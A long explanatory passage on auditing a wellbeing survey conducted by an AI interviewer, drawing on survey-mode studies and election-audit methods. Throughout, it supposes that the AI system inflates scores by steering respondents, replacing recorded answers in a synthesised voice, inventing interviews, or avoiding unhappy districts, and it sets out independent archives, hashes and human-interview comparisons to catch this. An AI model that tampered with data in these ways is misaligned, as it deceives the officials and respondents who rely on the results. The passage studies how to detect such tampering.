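For *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014) asked 3,938 members of an American online panel the same questions twice in 2012, an average of 26.6 days apart. They measured test–retest reliability, the correlation between the first and second answers. It would be 1 if everyone kept exactly the same position relative to everyone else, and about 0 if the first answers didn't help predict the second.

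| Question | Correlation between the two answers |
|---|---|
| Satisfied with life nowadays | 0.74 |
| Things I do are worthwhile | 0.65 |
| Happy yesterday | 0.57 |
| Anxious yesterday | 0.45 |

The two questions about yesterday have lower correlations partly because "yesterday" is a different day each time they are asked. Life satisfaction should be more stable over a month, but even the average of five related questions about it had a correlation of only 0.79.

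With an SD of 2 points and a correlation of 0.74, the difference between a person's two answers has an SD of 2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.74)), or about 1.4 points. If those differences follow a bell curve, only about a quarter of people would give the same whole number twice. An auditor who treated second answers like ballots would find mismatches in most records of an honest survey. A full recount wouldn't help, because Ana's second answer is no more correct than her first.

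Repeat interviews can still show whether the average has moved, since random changes in both directions tend to cancel out. About 800 would be enough to estimate the average change to within 0.1 points. The correlation can't reveal such a shift. It would still be 0.74 if the system had added one point to everybody's first answer, because people's relative positions would be the same.

A change in the average would then be hard to explain, because a month has passed, some people won't take a second call, and those who do may remember what they said. If the AI led Ana to raise her answer from 6 to 7, she might repeat the 7 to be consistent.

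Having the interviewer read the score back and ask whether it is right is quicker, but Barari and colleagues found that this is a weak check. In their study, chatbots categorized people's answers and asked them to confirm the categories. When people explained their views on the economy, they confirmed 96% of the chatbot's categories, but human coders agreed with only 67%.

Coders' mistakes may explain some of that gap, since respondents know best what they meant. But respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders used it for 10% to 40% of replies. Barari and colleagues suspect that respondents were inclined to say yes. In a wellbeing interview, Ana might agree to a 7 for the same reason.

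Survey firms use a more limited repeat interview called a back-check. A supervisor calls some respondents to confirm that the interview happened and asks again about things that shouldn't have changed, such as age or household size. This can expose interviewers who invent people or fill in questionnaires themselves. It could also expose an AI system that invented whole interviews, but it would not show whether the system had recorded a wellbeing rating of 7 when the respondent said 6.

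### Why a recording isn't a ballot

Unlike a paper ballot, which is legally the vote itself, a recording only documents a conversation, which in this survey the AI system conducted.

The closest equivalent to a recorded interview in elections is the touchscreen printout, which Stark does not accept as trustworthy evidence of what voters wanted. The recording is in some ways better evidence, since the auditor can hear the questions as well as the answer. It is worse in other ways, because many people have never rated their life numerically before the interviewer asks, whereas voters usually arrive knowing whom they want to vote for. The system could also try to influence respondents before the call, and the recording would not show it.

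If an election audit fails to confirm the reported result, a full hand count corrects it. Survey auditors could in principle listen to all 100,000 recordings, but they would learn only what people said to the AI. If the questions were biased, the full count would include the bias, and the only remedy would be to interview people again.

Auditors who can't do a full count can set a maximum sample size and declare the result unconfirmed if they reach it without confirming the claim. Their chance of confirming a false claim about the recordings stays within the risk limit, but they will sometimes fail to confirm a true one.

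Financial auditors are usually in a stronger position than either group. If a company reports a sale, the customer and the bank may have their own records of it, which the company can't easily alter. The only other party to an AI interview is the respondent, who usually keeps no record.

### Who keeps the recordings

The system that conducts the interviews should not store the recordings. If it can produce realistic speech, it may be able to replace Ana's "six" with a "seven" in her own voice. The telephone company or an independent archive could record the calls on equipment that the system can't reach. The company or archive would also give the auditors their list of interviews from its call records, so the system could not hide a call by leaving it out.

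The archive could publish a hash of each recording (a short code computed from the file) on the day of the call. If anyone later changed the file, its code would no longer match the published one. This would prevent anyone from altering a recording unnoticed once the sample is known, though it can't show that the original was genuine.

The list of scores raises a privacy problem, because few people would want their life satisfaction on a public website, even under a code number. Ek and colleagues mention two election methods, SOBA and VAULT, that could help. Both methods use cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The system would publish a sealed entry for every interview before the draw, and open only the entries that the auditors select. It couldn't change an entry after publishing it. Because only a few entries would be opened, auditors would still need a way to check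 that all the sealed scores average 7.4.

Respondents could keep copies too. After the call, Ana could receive a text message with her score and a key that opens her entry on the sealed list, so she wouldn't have to trust the archive. If she also had a copy of the recording, she could prove to an auditor that the entry differed from what she said.

Only a small share of respondents would need to check their scores for someone to see an alteration. If the system had altered 4% of the scores and 1% of the respondents checked theirs, about 40 of those 1,000 people would see a wrong score. Some might not notice, like the voters who overlooked errors on their printed ballots, so an absence of complaints would be weak evidence that the scores were unaltered. These volunteers would also not be a random sample. Respondents' copies could not replace the archive, because many people would delete theirs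 and the audit works only if no more than about 5.4% of records are missing.

A copy might also put some respondents at risk. Elections avoid giving voters proof of how they voted, because someone could use it to buy their vote or threaten them. Similarly, a programme official who wanted good results could ask participants to show their scores, or a violent partner could find a message showing that Ana had rated her life a 2. It would be safer to let people choose whether to receive a copy, and to let them hear the recording through the archive without storing it on their phone.

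## Interviewing a random subsample with humans

Even if auditors matched every score to its recording, they would not know what Ana would have told a neutral interviewer. To estimate that, an independent survey team has to interview people like her. In a split-mode comparison, the team randomly assigns people to an AI interviewer (the AI arm) or a human interviewer (the human arm). The discrepancy is the average answer in the AI arm minus the average answer in the human arm.

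The design goes back to the 1930s, when the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis began dividing survey samples into two or more subsamples selected by the same rules. CEC, an Indian producer of university course material, explains that each subsample then gives a valid estimate by itself. If a different investigator covers each subsample, a difference between the estimates that is too large to be chance points to the investigators rather than the population. Mahalanobis called these interpenetrating samples because the investigators work across the same area instead of taking one district each. Fienberg and Tanur (1987) discuss them as a way to embed experiments in surveys. In a split-mode comparison, one of the investigators is an AI system.

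### Setting up the two arms

In the imagined survey, most people would go to the AI arm and a small random subsample to the human arm:

1. People outside the AI system draw the survey's sample at random from the programme's full enrolment list.
2. Before anyone makes contact, a published formula assigns each person to an arm. Its seed comes from dice that people roll in public, as in an election audit.
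3. Both arms get the same invitation and the same payment, with the same number of call attempts at the same times of day.
4. Both kinds of interviewer use the telephone and ask the same questions in the same order.
5. The team compares everyone it assigned to the AI with everyone it assigned to a human, whoever actually interviewed them.

Random assignment balances the arms, on average, in everything that could affect wellbeing, including things nobody has measured. Any difference between their averages then comes from chance or from something that happened after assignment, and the team can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

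Comparing people by the arm they were assigned to matters when some of them switch. Suppose Ana is in the AI arm but hangs up and asks for a human interviewer. If the team moved people like her to the human arm, that arm would gain people who dislike talking to machines, and they may be more or less satisfied with their lives than average. Leaving them in the AI arm keeps the groups alike but shrinks the discrepancy. If the AI raises answers by 0.3 points and a fifth of its arm switch to a human, the discrepancy will be 0.24. The team can recover the 0.3 by dividing 0.24 by 0.8, the share of the arm the AI interviewed. This works only if nobody in the human arm switched and the first few seconds with the AI didn't affect what the switchers said later.

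### How refusals and free choice bring selection back

Unlike people who switch, people who refuse give no answer, and their absence can create a discrepancy even if both interviewers are neutral. Suppose people in the programme would average 7.1 with either interviewer, but a fifth of the AI arm refuse to talk to a machine, and those people would have averaged 6.1. The rest of the AI arm then average 7.35. If nobody refuses in the human arm, the discrepancy is 0.25, all of it due to selection (a difference in who answers) rather than measurement (a difference in what the same people say to different interviewers).

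Letting people choose their interviewer has the same effect on a larger scale. If people who prefer the AI would average 7.4 with either interviewer, and people who prefer a human would average 6.9, the discrepancy would be 0.5 even though the interviewer had no effect on the answers. The team could adjust for age and income, but this removes the bias only if they account for the link between people's preferences and their wellbeing.

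If the AI has to identify itself at the start of the call, some people will hang up. Concealing each person's assignment until they have agreed to either kind of interview partly solves this, because people who would never talk to an AI then drop out of both arms equally. But the comparison covers only the people who remain, and some of them may still hang up when they learn which interviewer they have.

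Worst-case assumptions about the people who don't respond leave too wide a range to be of much use. If 22% of an arm give no answer on a 0-to-10 scale, their average could be anywhere from 0 to 10, which leaves a 2.2-point range for the arm's true average. The team can instead check whether similar shares of each arm responded and whether respondents in different arms have similar enrolment records. Similar records are reassuring, though the respondents could still differ in something the records don't contain.

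An AI system could also tamper with the results by influencing who gets interviewed. If it gave up early on reaching people in unhappy districts, it would produce a discrepancy without altering any answer. The team should therefore report the discrepancy both unweighted and after weighting the respondents in each arm to match the enrolment list. If weighting by district makes the discrepancy disappear, the likely cause is a difference in whom each arm reached.

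### An experiment with phones in Nigeria

*The Effect of Survey Mode on Data Quality* (Castaing, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) separates selection from measurement in a comparison of phone and in-person interviews in rural Nigeria, all conducted by humans. An ordinary phone survey would have missed households without phones, so the researchers gave a phone to all 937 households in the experiment. They randomly assigned 464 households to a phone interview first and 473 to an in-person interview first. They then tried to interview the same people using the other method, on average just under six days later.

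In one question, people placed themselves on a ladder with ten steps. The question's wording put the people with the most money, the most education and the best jobs at the top, according to *The effect of survey mode on data quality* (Markhof, Castaing and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides about the experiment. The ladder therefore measures where people think they stand in society more than how satisfied they are.

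| Comparison | In person | By phone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, first interviews only | 4.48 | 3.68 | −0.80 |
| Same people, both interviews | 4.49 | 3.72 | −0.77 |

The margin of error on the −0.80 is about 0.28 steps, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Phone ownership is also unlikely to explain it, since everybody had a phone. Markhof and colleagues report that households that already owned a phone placed themselves 0.38 steps higher than the others, so ownership would have mattered in a normal phone survey. If a quarter of households had no phone, calling only the owners would have raised the phone average by about 0.1 steps and hidden part of the drop.

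The phones and payments also kept refusals low. Only 8% of people didn't respond by phone, compared with 35% in another Nigerian phone survey that drew on the same household panel.

Interviewing people twice lets researchers compare each person's answers with their own, so differences between people no longer affect the comparison. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it, as they may when an auditor calls back, which would hide a real difference between the interviewers. The first interview may also make people think about their lives and change what they say in the second.

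If everyone spoke to the AI first, the team could not separate the effect of the interviewer from the effect of answering a second time. Randomizing the order solves this on average, because the AI and the human interviewers each conduct about half of the first interviews and half of the second ones. People may still repeat their earlier answers, but the team can look for that by analyzing the first interviews separately, since nobody in those has an earlier answer to remember.

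In Nigeria the two comparisons nearly agree, which suggests that memory did little to shrink the difference. Castaing and colleagues found no evidence of order effects overall, but their test for the ladder was too imprecise to rule out an effect large enough to matter when looking for a 0.2-point discrepancy. The phone effect changed by 0.09 steps between first and second interviews, with a margin of error of about 0.44.

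The gap between phone and in-person answers did shrink on a related question, which asked people where they expected to stand in five years. Phone answers were 0.86 steps higher in first interviews, but only about 0.33 steps higher in second interviews. Chance alone would produce a change that large about 3% of the time, and the researchers tested twenty outcomes, so it may be a fluke.

The −0.80 reflects other differences between the two modes besides the telephone. Different interviewers worked in each mode. The in-person questions were part of a household survey that averaged 238 minutes, and the researchers couldn't rule out an effect of its length, although most of the questions came early. Phone respondents received airtime worth about $1.75, while households interviewed in person received a food flask. A comparison of AI and human interviewers would have the same problem if the human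 calls were longer or respondents were paid more for them.

Castaing (2026) registered a follow-up in Bangladesh, *Experiments on survey measurement error and high frequency data collection in Bangladesh*, which randomly assigns people to phone or in-person interviews within each survey round. For this study, Markhof and colleagues plan to assign interviewers at random to both kinds of interview and record the audio. Using the same interviewers in both modes removes one of the Nigerian study's main ambiguities. A split-mode comparison with an AI can't keep the interviewers the same, because the interviewer is what differs between the modes.

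### How many human interviews are enough

Suppose the team wants to detect a discrepancy of 0.2 points, the distance between the published 7.4 and the 7.2 the programme needs. It uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true discrepancy of that size. With two equal arms, the number of people in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / 0.2².

The test flags a discrepancy if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. It would flag a true discrepancy of exactly 1.96 standard errors only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. If the true discrepancy is 0.84 standard errors larger, the chance rises to 80%. To detect a discrepancy of 0.2 points with that probability, 0.2 points must equal 2.8 standard errors, which requires about 1,570 people in each arm if the SD is 2.

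If the AI arm is very large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human arm. The 2 at the front of the formula then disappears, so the study needs about 784 human interviews. With 100,000 people in the AI arm, it needs 790.

Unequal arms also make sense when one kind of interview costs more. Glazerman used them to compare phone and in-person interviews in the baseline survey of a trial with Ugandan savings groups.

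These numbers assume that the human interviews are independent. But people who talk to the same interviewer tend to give slightly more similar answers, perhaps because one interviewer sounds sympathetic and another rushed. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers. Published estimates range from about 0.005 to 0.1 for face-to-face surveys and are usually lower for telephone surveys. With an SD of 2, even a correlation of 0.02 means that interviewers' averages are typically 0.28 points above or below the overall average.

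The required sample grows by the design effect, a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of interviews each interviewer conducts and ρ is the intraclass correlation. If each interviewer conducts 50 interviews and the correlation is 0.02, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The human arm then needs about 1,550 interviews instead of 784, which would take 31 interviewers.

| Discrepancy to detect | Each of two equal arms | Human arm if the AI arm is very large | The same human arm with interviewer clustering |
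|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,270 | 3,140 | 6,210 |
| 0.2 | 1,570 | 784 | 1,550 |
| 0.3 | 700 | 350 | 690 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 125 | 250 |

Having humans interview 1,550 respondents would give about a 99% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 points, enough to turn a true score of 7.1 into a published 7.4.

Hiring more interviewers helps more than having each one conduct more interviews. If 93 interviewers conducted about ten interviews each, the total of about 925 would be enough to detect a discrepancy of 0.2. If eight interviewers conducted 200 each, the 1,600 interviews would provide only as much information as about 320 independent ones. With 15 interviewers or fewer, no number of interviews would be enough to detect a discrepancy of that size, because adding interviews would not average out the differences between interviewers.

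The design effect doesn't apply to the AI arm in the same way. The AI system is like a single interviewer who conducts 100,000 interviews, and the team is trying to measure any tendency it has to push answers up or down.

Interviewing the same people twice would take fewer human interviews. Kapteyn and colleagues found a month-to-month correlation of 0.74 for life satisfaction. At that correlation, about 410 people would be enough before allowing for clustering, roughly half of the 784. The reduction depends on people answering fairly consistently, but on the Nigerian study's wellbeing questions, about a third of answers differed by three or more steps between the two interviews.

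Separate groups are worth the extra cost for detecting tampering, because a person who has never spoken to the AI can't repeat an answer that the AI led them to give. If the budget allows, the team could also have the AI call back some people from the human arm and have humans call back some from the AI arm, while keeping first interviews as the main comparison.

All these figures count completed interviews. If 78% of people respond, the team must assign about 1,990 people to the human arm to get 1,550 interviews. About 5% of Lang and Eskenazi's direct calls in Peru ended in a complete interview. At that rate, 1,550 interviews would take about 30,000 calls. With so few people answering, a small difference in who picks up could easily outweigh a discrepancy of 0.2.

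### Whether to trust the human interviewers

A discrepancy between the AI's and the humans' results doesn't show whose answers were closer to the truth. Castaing and colleagues had no objective measure for judging phone and in-person answers, and a life satisfaction survey doesn't have one either. The human arm has faults of its own, but it is useful because a fault in the AI system can't affect it, as long as the human arm has its own staff, software and phone lines.

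Dillon, Karlan and Udry (2026) used back-checks from nine large household surveys and found strong evidence that answers varied with the interviewer, both face to face and by telephone. They also rejected the idea that these effects were ordinary random noise, so a bigger sample would not necessarily cancel them out.

Questions about wellbeing may be particularly vulnerable to interviewer effects. *Separating interviewer and sampling point effects* (Schnell and Kreuter, 2005), a study of fear of crime, compared how much people's answers resembled those of their neighbours with how much they resembled those of others who had the same interviewer. For most questions, the interviewer mattered more. Schnell and Kreuter attribute this to people having no firm answer in mind, which let the interviewer influence how they understood the question. The same may be true of people rating their life for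 the first time.

The team can learn how much its interviewers differ only if it also assigns respondents to them at random. Otherwise, an interviewer who works in a poor district may seem to be causing low answers that are due to the district. *The anchoring method*, an article on estimating interviewer effects without random assignment, warns that this mistake could lead managers to criticise interviewers who are doing their job well. Random assignment is easier by telephone because nobody has to travel.

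The setting can matter as much as the interviewer. Chadi's *Third Person Effects in Interview Responses on Life Satisfaction* found that people in a large German survey reported significantly higher satisfaction when someone else was present. If humans interviewed people at home with their families present while the AI called them on their mobiles, people in the human arm might report higher satisfaction for that reason alone.

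People may also answer a stranger differently from someone they have met. Baseler, Chen and Ginn (2026), in *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?*, tested this with 1,067 small-business owners in Kampala, Uganda, who had taken part in earlier surveys. The researchers randomly assigned each owner to an interviewer the owner had met or a new one, and separately to a phone or in-person interview. They completed 836 interviews, with response rates of around 78% in every group, and compared owners by the group they were assigned to.

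People gave familiar interviewers fewer socially desirable answers on sensitive subjects such as refugees and domestic violence. The difference was 0.15 SD, but its p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The researchers think people were more honest with someone they knew, but they couldn't check anyone's true opinions. Some individual answers differed much more. For example, refugees were 27 percentage points less likely to tell a familiar interviewer that they felt connected with Uganda.

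Familiarity with the interviewer had no detectable effect on a combined index of wellbeing and trust in other people (0.03 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.12). If the same range applied to life satisfaction with an SD of 2, familiarity could lower the average by almost 0.2 points or raise it by 0.3, so the study can't rule out an effect large enough to matter here. It's safest to use human interviewers who have never met the respondents and don't work for the programme, because someone like Ana may hesitate to say 3 if she recognises her caseworker's voice.

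The Ugandan study also shows why it is risky to borrow a mode effect from another study. Its phone answers on the wellbeing index were about 0.1 SD higher than in-person ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the Nigerian ladder, phone answers were nearly half an SD lower. The questions and the respondents both differed between the studies. The Ugandans lived in a city and had all been interviewed before.

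**Invented interviews.** Human interviewers can also fill in questionnaires without calling anyone. Someone who does this to save work has no reason to push the average up or down, and would probably choose ordinary scores. Hiding the AI's 0.3-point shift would take more deliberate effort. If true answers averaged 7.1, interviewers would have to invent about 16% of the interviews in the human arm and record a 9 in every one.

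In *Who Guards the Data?*, Abate and colleagues (2026) plan to test whether an interviewer's honesty predicts the quality of their data. Before large surveys in Ethiopia and Kenya, interviewers toss a coin 30 times in private and are paid for each head they report. The researchers then assign respondents to interviewers at random and compare the data each interviewer collects. The coin test can reveal dishonesty in a group but is weak evidence against any one person, because about two out of 42 honest interviewers would get 20 or more heads by chance.

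The team could get more direct evidence by recording the human calls in the same independent archive as the AI calls. Auditors could then sample calls from both arms, and an interview that never happened would have no call record. An interviewer could still phone a friend who pretends to be Ana, so the team would also need back-checks.

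## How much wellbeing reports change between human interviews, telephone and web

Switching a survey between in-person interviews, telephone calls and web forms could move its average by several tenths of a point without any tampering, which is more than the 0.2-point margin in the imagined survey. Most estimates of these mode effects come from surveys in which circumstances determined who answered in which mode, so they combine differences between the groups of people with the effect of the mode on their answers. A recent experiment in England assigned the mode at random.

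### A randomized experiment in England

Wright, Tomova and colleagues (2026) compared web questionnaires, video calls and in-person interviews in *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Mixed-Mode Survey Designs on Item Measurement*. Recruiters signed up 1,800 people aged 20 to 40, at home and in the street, in 200 areas, before anyone knew which mode each person would get. In January and February 2024, 582 people filled in the web questionnaire, 545 spoke to an interviewer on Microsoft Teams and 565 met one in person. Everyone received a £20 voucher.

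People who answered on the web reported life satisfaction 0.27 SD lower than people who answered in person (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.38). At the usual SD of 2 points, that is a difference of about 0.5 points (roughly 0.3 to 0.8). No other question in the study showed a larger effect. Only eight of the 111 comparisons showed a difference above 0.2 SD, and seven of those were between web and in-person answers.

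Video and in-person answers were closer together. Wright and colleagues give no separate figure for life satisfaction in their text, but their other results imply a range. The eighth comparison above 0.2 SD was about having someone to feel close to, so the video average for life satisfaction was within 0.2 SD of both the others. Those two were 0.27 SD apart, so the video average must be between them, 0.07 to 0.2 SD (0.14 to 0.4 points) below the in-person average. Chance could shift an estimate from groups this size by about 0.1 SD in either direction.

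The random assignment didn't balance the groups perfectly. The share of men, for example, differed by ten percentage points between the web and in-person groups. The researchers adjusted for gender, education and social grade (a British classification based on occupation), and the estimates changed little. Each participant had also agreed to a second survey two weeks later, in a separately randomized mode, so the researchers compared first-survey answers between the groups assigned to different modes for the second. The second mode couldn't have affected those earlier answers, so any differences would suggest that the groups were unlike to begin with. The researchers found few differences and no pattern among them. This is reassuring, but the check couldn't detect a problem that affected only the first assignment.

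### Making a good impression

The usual explanation for lower scores on the web is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Giving a low score to an interviewer in person is harder than clicking on it. The English results fit this explanation in one respect, because answers to sensitive questions differed most. Web respondents reported more symptoms of depression (by 0.25 SD) and anxiety, more money trouble and less trust in other people than in-person respondents did, while answers about age, region and family hardly differed. Web respondents also reported lower incomes, but that result is less certain because many more people in the in-person group did not answer the income question.

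*Happy talk* (Dolan and Kavetsos, 2016) reviews earlier studies that point the same way. British workers in one long-running survey rated their job satisfaction both to an interviewer and on a form, and gave the interviewer higher ratings. Australians reported financial difficulty about a third less often to an interviewer than on a form. Two economists called this the "put on a good show for the visitor" effect.

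In England, in-person respondents answered the life satisfaction question and several other sensitive ones by typing into a computer the interviewer handed them, rather than telling the interviewer. If social desirability affected answers only when people said them aloud, this should have removed most of the effect, but life satisfaction still showed the largest difference in the study.

Wright and colleagues note the puzzle but do not resolve it. They doubt that the type of device is responsible, since similar numbers of web and video respondents used smartphones. Perhaps people kept up the impression they had made on the interviewer, or suspected that the interviewer could see the screen. Perhaps talking to a friendly person puts people in a better mood. The setting also differed, since web respondents were more likely to answer late at night or early in the morning. The experiment measured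 the combined effect of all these things, and the explanation matters for anyone who hopes to remove a mode effect by letting people key in their answers privately.

### Web answers in Luxembourg and Flanders

Two other comparisons also found lower life satisfaction when people answered without an interviewer, though neither assigned the mode at random.

*Comparability of web and telephone surveys for the measurement of subjective well-being* (Sarracino, Riillo and Mikucka, 2017) used a national survey in Luxembourg that interviewed about half its sample by telephone and half on the web each year from 2013 to 2015. Respondents said how strongly they agreed that they were satisfied with their lives, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 4.15 by telephone and 4.00 on the web, a gap of nearly 0.4 points when rescaled to a 0-to-10 scale.

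The researchers drew the telephone sample from the landline directory and the web sample from a list of people who had agreed to take part in online surveys. They kept only people who had both a landline and an internet connection, and found that the remaining differences in age, gender, education, work and income explained essentially none of the gap. People who sign up for online surveys might still be less satisfied for reasons the survey didn't record.

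The difference between telephone and web was also larger at the bottom of the scale than the average shows. About 13% of web respondents disagreed that they were satisfied with their lives, compared with 5% of telephone respondents, while the share who strongly agreed was nearly the same in both modes. Web respondents were also less likely to choose the neutral middle option. The OECD recommends tracking the share of dissatisfied people alongside the average. A government that did so could see that share almost triple after switching from telephone to web.

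Social desirability could produce this pattern, but Sarracino and colleagues suggest two other habits might contribute. People on the telephone tend to favour the last option they hear, while people reading a list tend to favour the first. Some people also agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which would raise scores on "I am satisfied with my life". That habit should matter less for the standard question, because "how satisfied are you" isn't a statement people can agree with.

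In 2021, the Flemish statistics office switched completely from face-to-face surveys to questionnaires that people fill in themselves, on the web or on paper. Verlet and Callens (2025), in *Modes and Measurement of Subjective Well-Being in Flanders*, report that average life satisfaction was consistently 7.6 in the face-to-face surveys from 2008 to 2018. Six measurements with the new method between 2021 and 2024 averaged 7.3.

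Verlet and Callens ask whether the 0.3-point drop is real or due to the switch from face-to-face interviews. A steady level before the switch and a steady lower level after it would fit a mode effect. However, the pandemic fell between the two periods, and no group was interviewed face to face after 2021, so the effects of the pandemic and the switch can't be separated. If the office had kept even a small random subsample of face-to-face interviews, it could have measured the mode effect directly.

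### Why telephone answers don't fit

British data from 2011 and 2012 don't show wellbeing scores falling from in-person interviews to telephone interviews to web forms. Scores should fall in that order if people present themselves more positively the closer the interviewer is.

Dolan and Kavetsos used the Annual Population Survey, a large household survey that asks the four standard British wellbeing questions. They compared 59,117 people who answered the life satisfaction question face to face with 17,660 who answered by telephone. The average was 7.30 in person and 7.80 by telephone, a difference of 0.49 points. Telephone respondents also reported that their activities felt more worthwhile and that they were happier and less anxious.

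The survey didn't assign people to telephone or in-person interviews at random. First interviews were normally in person, but interviewers could telephone addresses whose numbers were easy to find. The people they telephoned were older on average (59 against 50) and more likely to be married, and both tend to go with higher life satisfaction at that age. Dolan and Kavetsos looked only at first interviews, because people could choose to have later ones by telephone, and happier people might have chosen this more often. They then adjusted for age, gender, marriage, work, education, disability, ethnicity, region and the timing of the interview.

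That reduced the life satisfaction gap to 0.26 points, which is still about as large as the difference they found between people with a degree and people with no qualifications, and more than a quarter of the drop that goes with being unemployed. The margin of error is only about 0.06 because the sample was so large, but it allows only for chance. The characteristics the survey recorded account for nearly half of the original gap, so others it didn't record, such as household income, could account for some of the rest. Adding individual pay for people in work barely changed the result, but most of the telephone respondents weren't working.

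The Office for National Statistics, or ONS, which runs the survey, repeated the comparison for 2019 and got a very different answer.

| Question | Telephone minus face to face, 2011–12 | The same after adjustment | Telephone minus face to face, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with life | +0.49 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| Things I do are worthwhile | +0.45 | +0.24 | +0.01 |
| Happy yesterday | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.04 |
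| Anxious yesterday | −0.30 | −0.10 | +0.14 |

The gap in life satisfaction had almost disappeared, and the gap in anxiety had reversed. Among people aged 75 and over, anxiety scores were about a fifth higher by telephone than in person.

The two analyses aren't quite comparable. ONS included later interviews, which usually took place by telephone, so many of its telephone respondents had answered the survey before. ONS also didn't separate the effect of the telephone from differences between the people interviewed each way. Renters and young people were more likely to be interviewed face to face, and renters report lower life satisfaction. This should raise the telephone average, so a raw gap of only 0.04 suggests that the telephone itself didn't have a large positive effect in 2019.

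ONS then suspended face-to-face interviews on 17 March 2020 because of the pandemic and moved everyone to the telephone. Wellbeing itself worsened that spring, so comparing reports from before and after could not isolate the effect of the switch. Analysts instead used interviews from January to March, when the survey still used both modes, and reweighted the telephone respondents to represent the whole population. Life satisfaction, happiness and the sense of doing worthwhile things did not change significantly, but average anxiety rose slightly.

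Switching modes also changed who took part. Renters fell from 27% of respondents to 21% within one quarter, and ONS had to add housing tenure to its weights.

Social desirability doesn't easily explain the 2011–12 result. Dolan and Kavetsos point out that the interviewer is closer in a face-to-face interview, yet people reported being happier on the telephone. They suggest that people pay less attention to a telephone interview and answer less accurately. People who find the question hard to interpret may also choose higher ratings when nobody is there to clarify it. About 22.5% of people with no qualifications rated their lives 10 out of 10, compared with 9% of graduates, but that difference alone doesn't show that the telephone leads less educated people to choose the top of the scale.

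Social desirability might still explain the differences between telephone and face-to-face answers if people feel more need to impress a stranger than someone they trust. In the Ugandan experiment, small-business owners gave fewer socially desirable answers to interviewers they had met before, and a telephone interviewer may seem more of a stranger than one who visits. This could explain why telephone respondents reported higher satisfaction and lower anxiety in 2011–12, but not the 2019 results, in which they reported slightly more satisfaction and clearly more anxiety.

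In a randomized study in Nigeria, people placed themselves 0.8 steps lower on a ten-step social ladder by telephone than face to face, which is the opposite direction to the British data. It would therefore be unwise to assume that switching from face-to-face to telephone interviews either raises or lowers wellbeing scores.

Even within one country, a single estimate of how much the survey method changes answers may not apply to everyone. ONS tested 57 population groups separately, including age groups, ethnic groups and people in different kinds of housing. After correcting for the number of tests, it found a significant telephone effect on life satisfaction in 11 groups and on anxiety in 30. Participants in a national support programme are unlikely to resemble the general population, so an estimate from a national survey could be wrong for them.

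Mode effects can also vary between closely related questions. *Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys* (2024) examined nine questions about depression in the US Health and Retirement Study and found that average answers differed between face-to-face and telephone interviews on four. On seven of the nine, answers varied more between interviewers in person than by telephone, which is the usual pattern, but the difference was statistically significant for only one question.

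### Whether mode changes who appears satisfied

Officials usually want more than an average. They may ask whether unemployed participants are less satisfied than others, or whether income makes much difference. A mode that lowers everyone's score by half a point leaves the gaps between groups unchanged, but one that affects some groups more than others can change a survey's conclusions about who is struggling. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

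Dolan and Kavetsos analysed British telephone and face-to-face answers separately and found that some characteristics were related to life satisfaction differently in the two modes. In person, people with a degree scored 0.32 points higher than people with no qualifications, other things being equal. By telephone the difference was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the published standard errors are right, chance is very unlikely to explain the change. Being out of the labour force went with lower life satisfaction in person but not by telephone. Unemployed people scored almost one point lower in both modes.

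The disappearance of the education effect on the telephone fits their idea that less educated people give higher ratings in that mode, which would close the gap with more educated people. It could also reflect differences in who answered by telephone. Those respondents were older and more than half of them were neither working nor looking for work, and a degree may make less difference to people who have retired. Because people weren't assigned to modes at random, the analysis can't separate these explanations.

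In Luxembourg, income was more strongly related to life satisfaction on the web than by telephone. People in the richest fifth of households were more likely than people in the poorest fifth to strongly agree that they were satisfied with their lives, by 21 percentage points by telephone and 40 points on the web. Sarracino and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the consequences for statistical inference are negligible, because the same characteristics went with higher or lower wellbeing in both modes. That is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know whether richer people are more satisfied, but less helpful to a government estimating how much an income supplement would improve people's lives, since the web results suggest nearly twice the effect.

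Wright and colleagues also report reassuring results, but on a narrower problem. They used two long-running British studies of young adults in which most people had answered on the web and the rest in person. For each person who had answered in person, they subtracted the mode effect from their English experiment to predict what that person would have said on the web. This correction changed the links between pairs of characteristics by 0.004 SD on average and by 0.024 SD at most.

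Wright and colleagues measured the distortion that comes from mixing modes. Suppose graduates and non-graduates are equally satisfied, but 90% of graduates answer on the web and only 50% of non-graduates do. If the web lowers every answer by 0.5 points, the graduates' average falls by 0.45 and the non-graduates' by 0.25, so graduates appear 0.2 points less satisfied. In the two British studies this distortion was tiny, partly because only about 21% of people in one and 10% in the other had answered in person. Wright and colleagues warn that it could matter in surveys with a more even split between modes or stronger selection into them.

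The calculation applied the same correction to everyone for each question, so it could not detect a mode effect that differs between graduates and non-graduates, which is what Dolan and Kavetsos reported. The two results are therefore compatible. Wright and colleagues cite *Happy talk* among seven earlier studies that found generally small differences in such links, but *Happy talk* describes some of these differences as substantial. The disagreement is partly about what counts as small. Most of the links in the British data held when the mode changed, but the few that didn't include education, which policymakers often care about.

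Adjusting for mode in a mixed-mode survey, as one would for age or income, can make the results less accurate if people chose their own mode, a problem that random assignment avoids. Suppose older people and people with poor computer skills tend to avoid the web. Someone with poor computer skills who used it anyway probably had another reason to do so, such as being young. Looking within one mode can therefore create a link between age and computer skills that doesn't exist in the population. In one of the two British studies, adjusting for mode moved 52% of the links further from what a web-only survey would have found, though by very small amounts.

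### The estimates side by side

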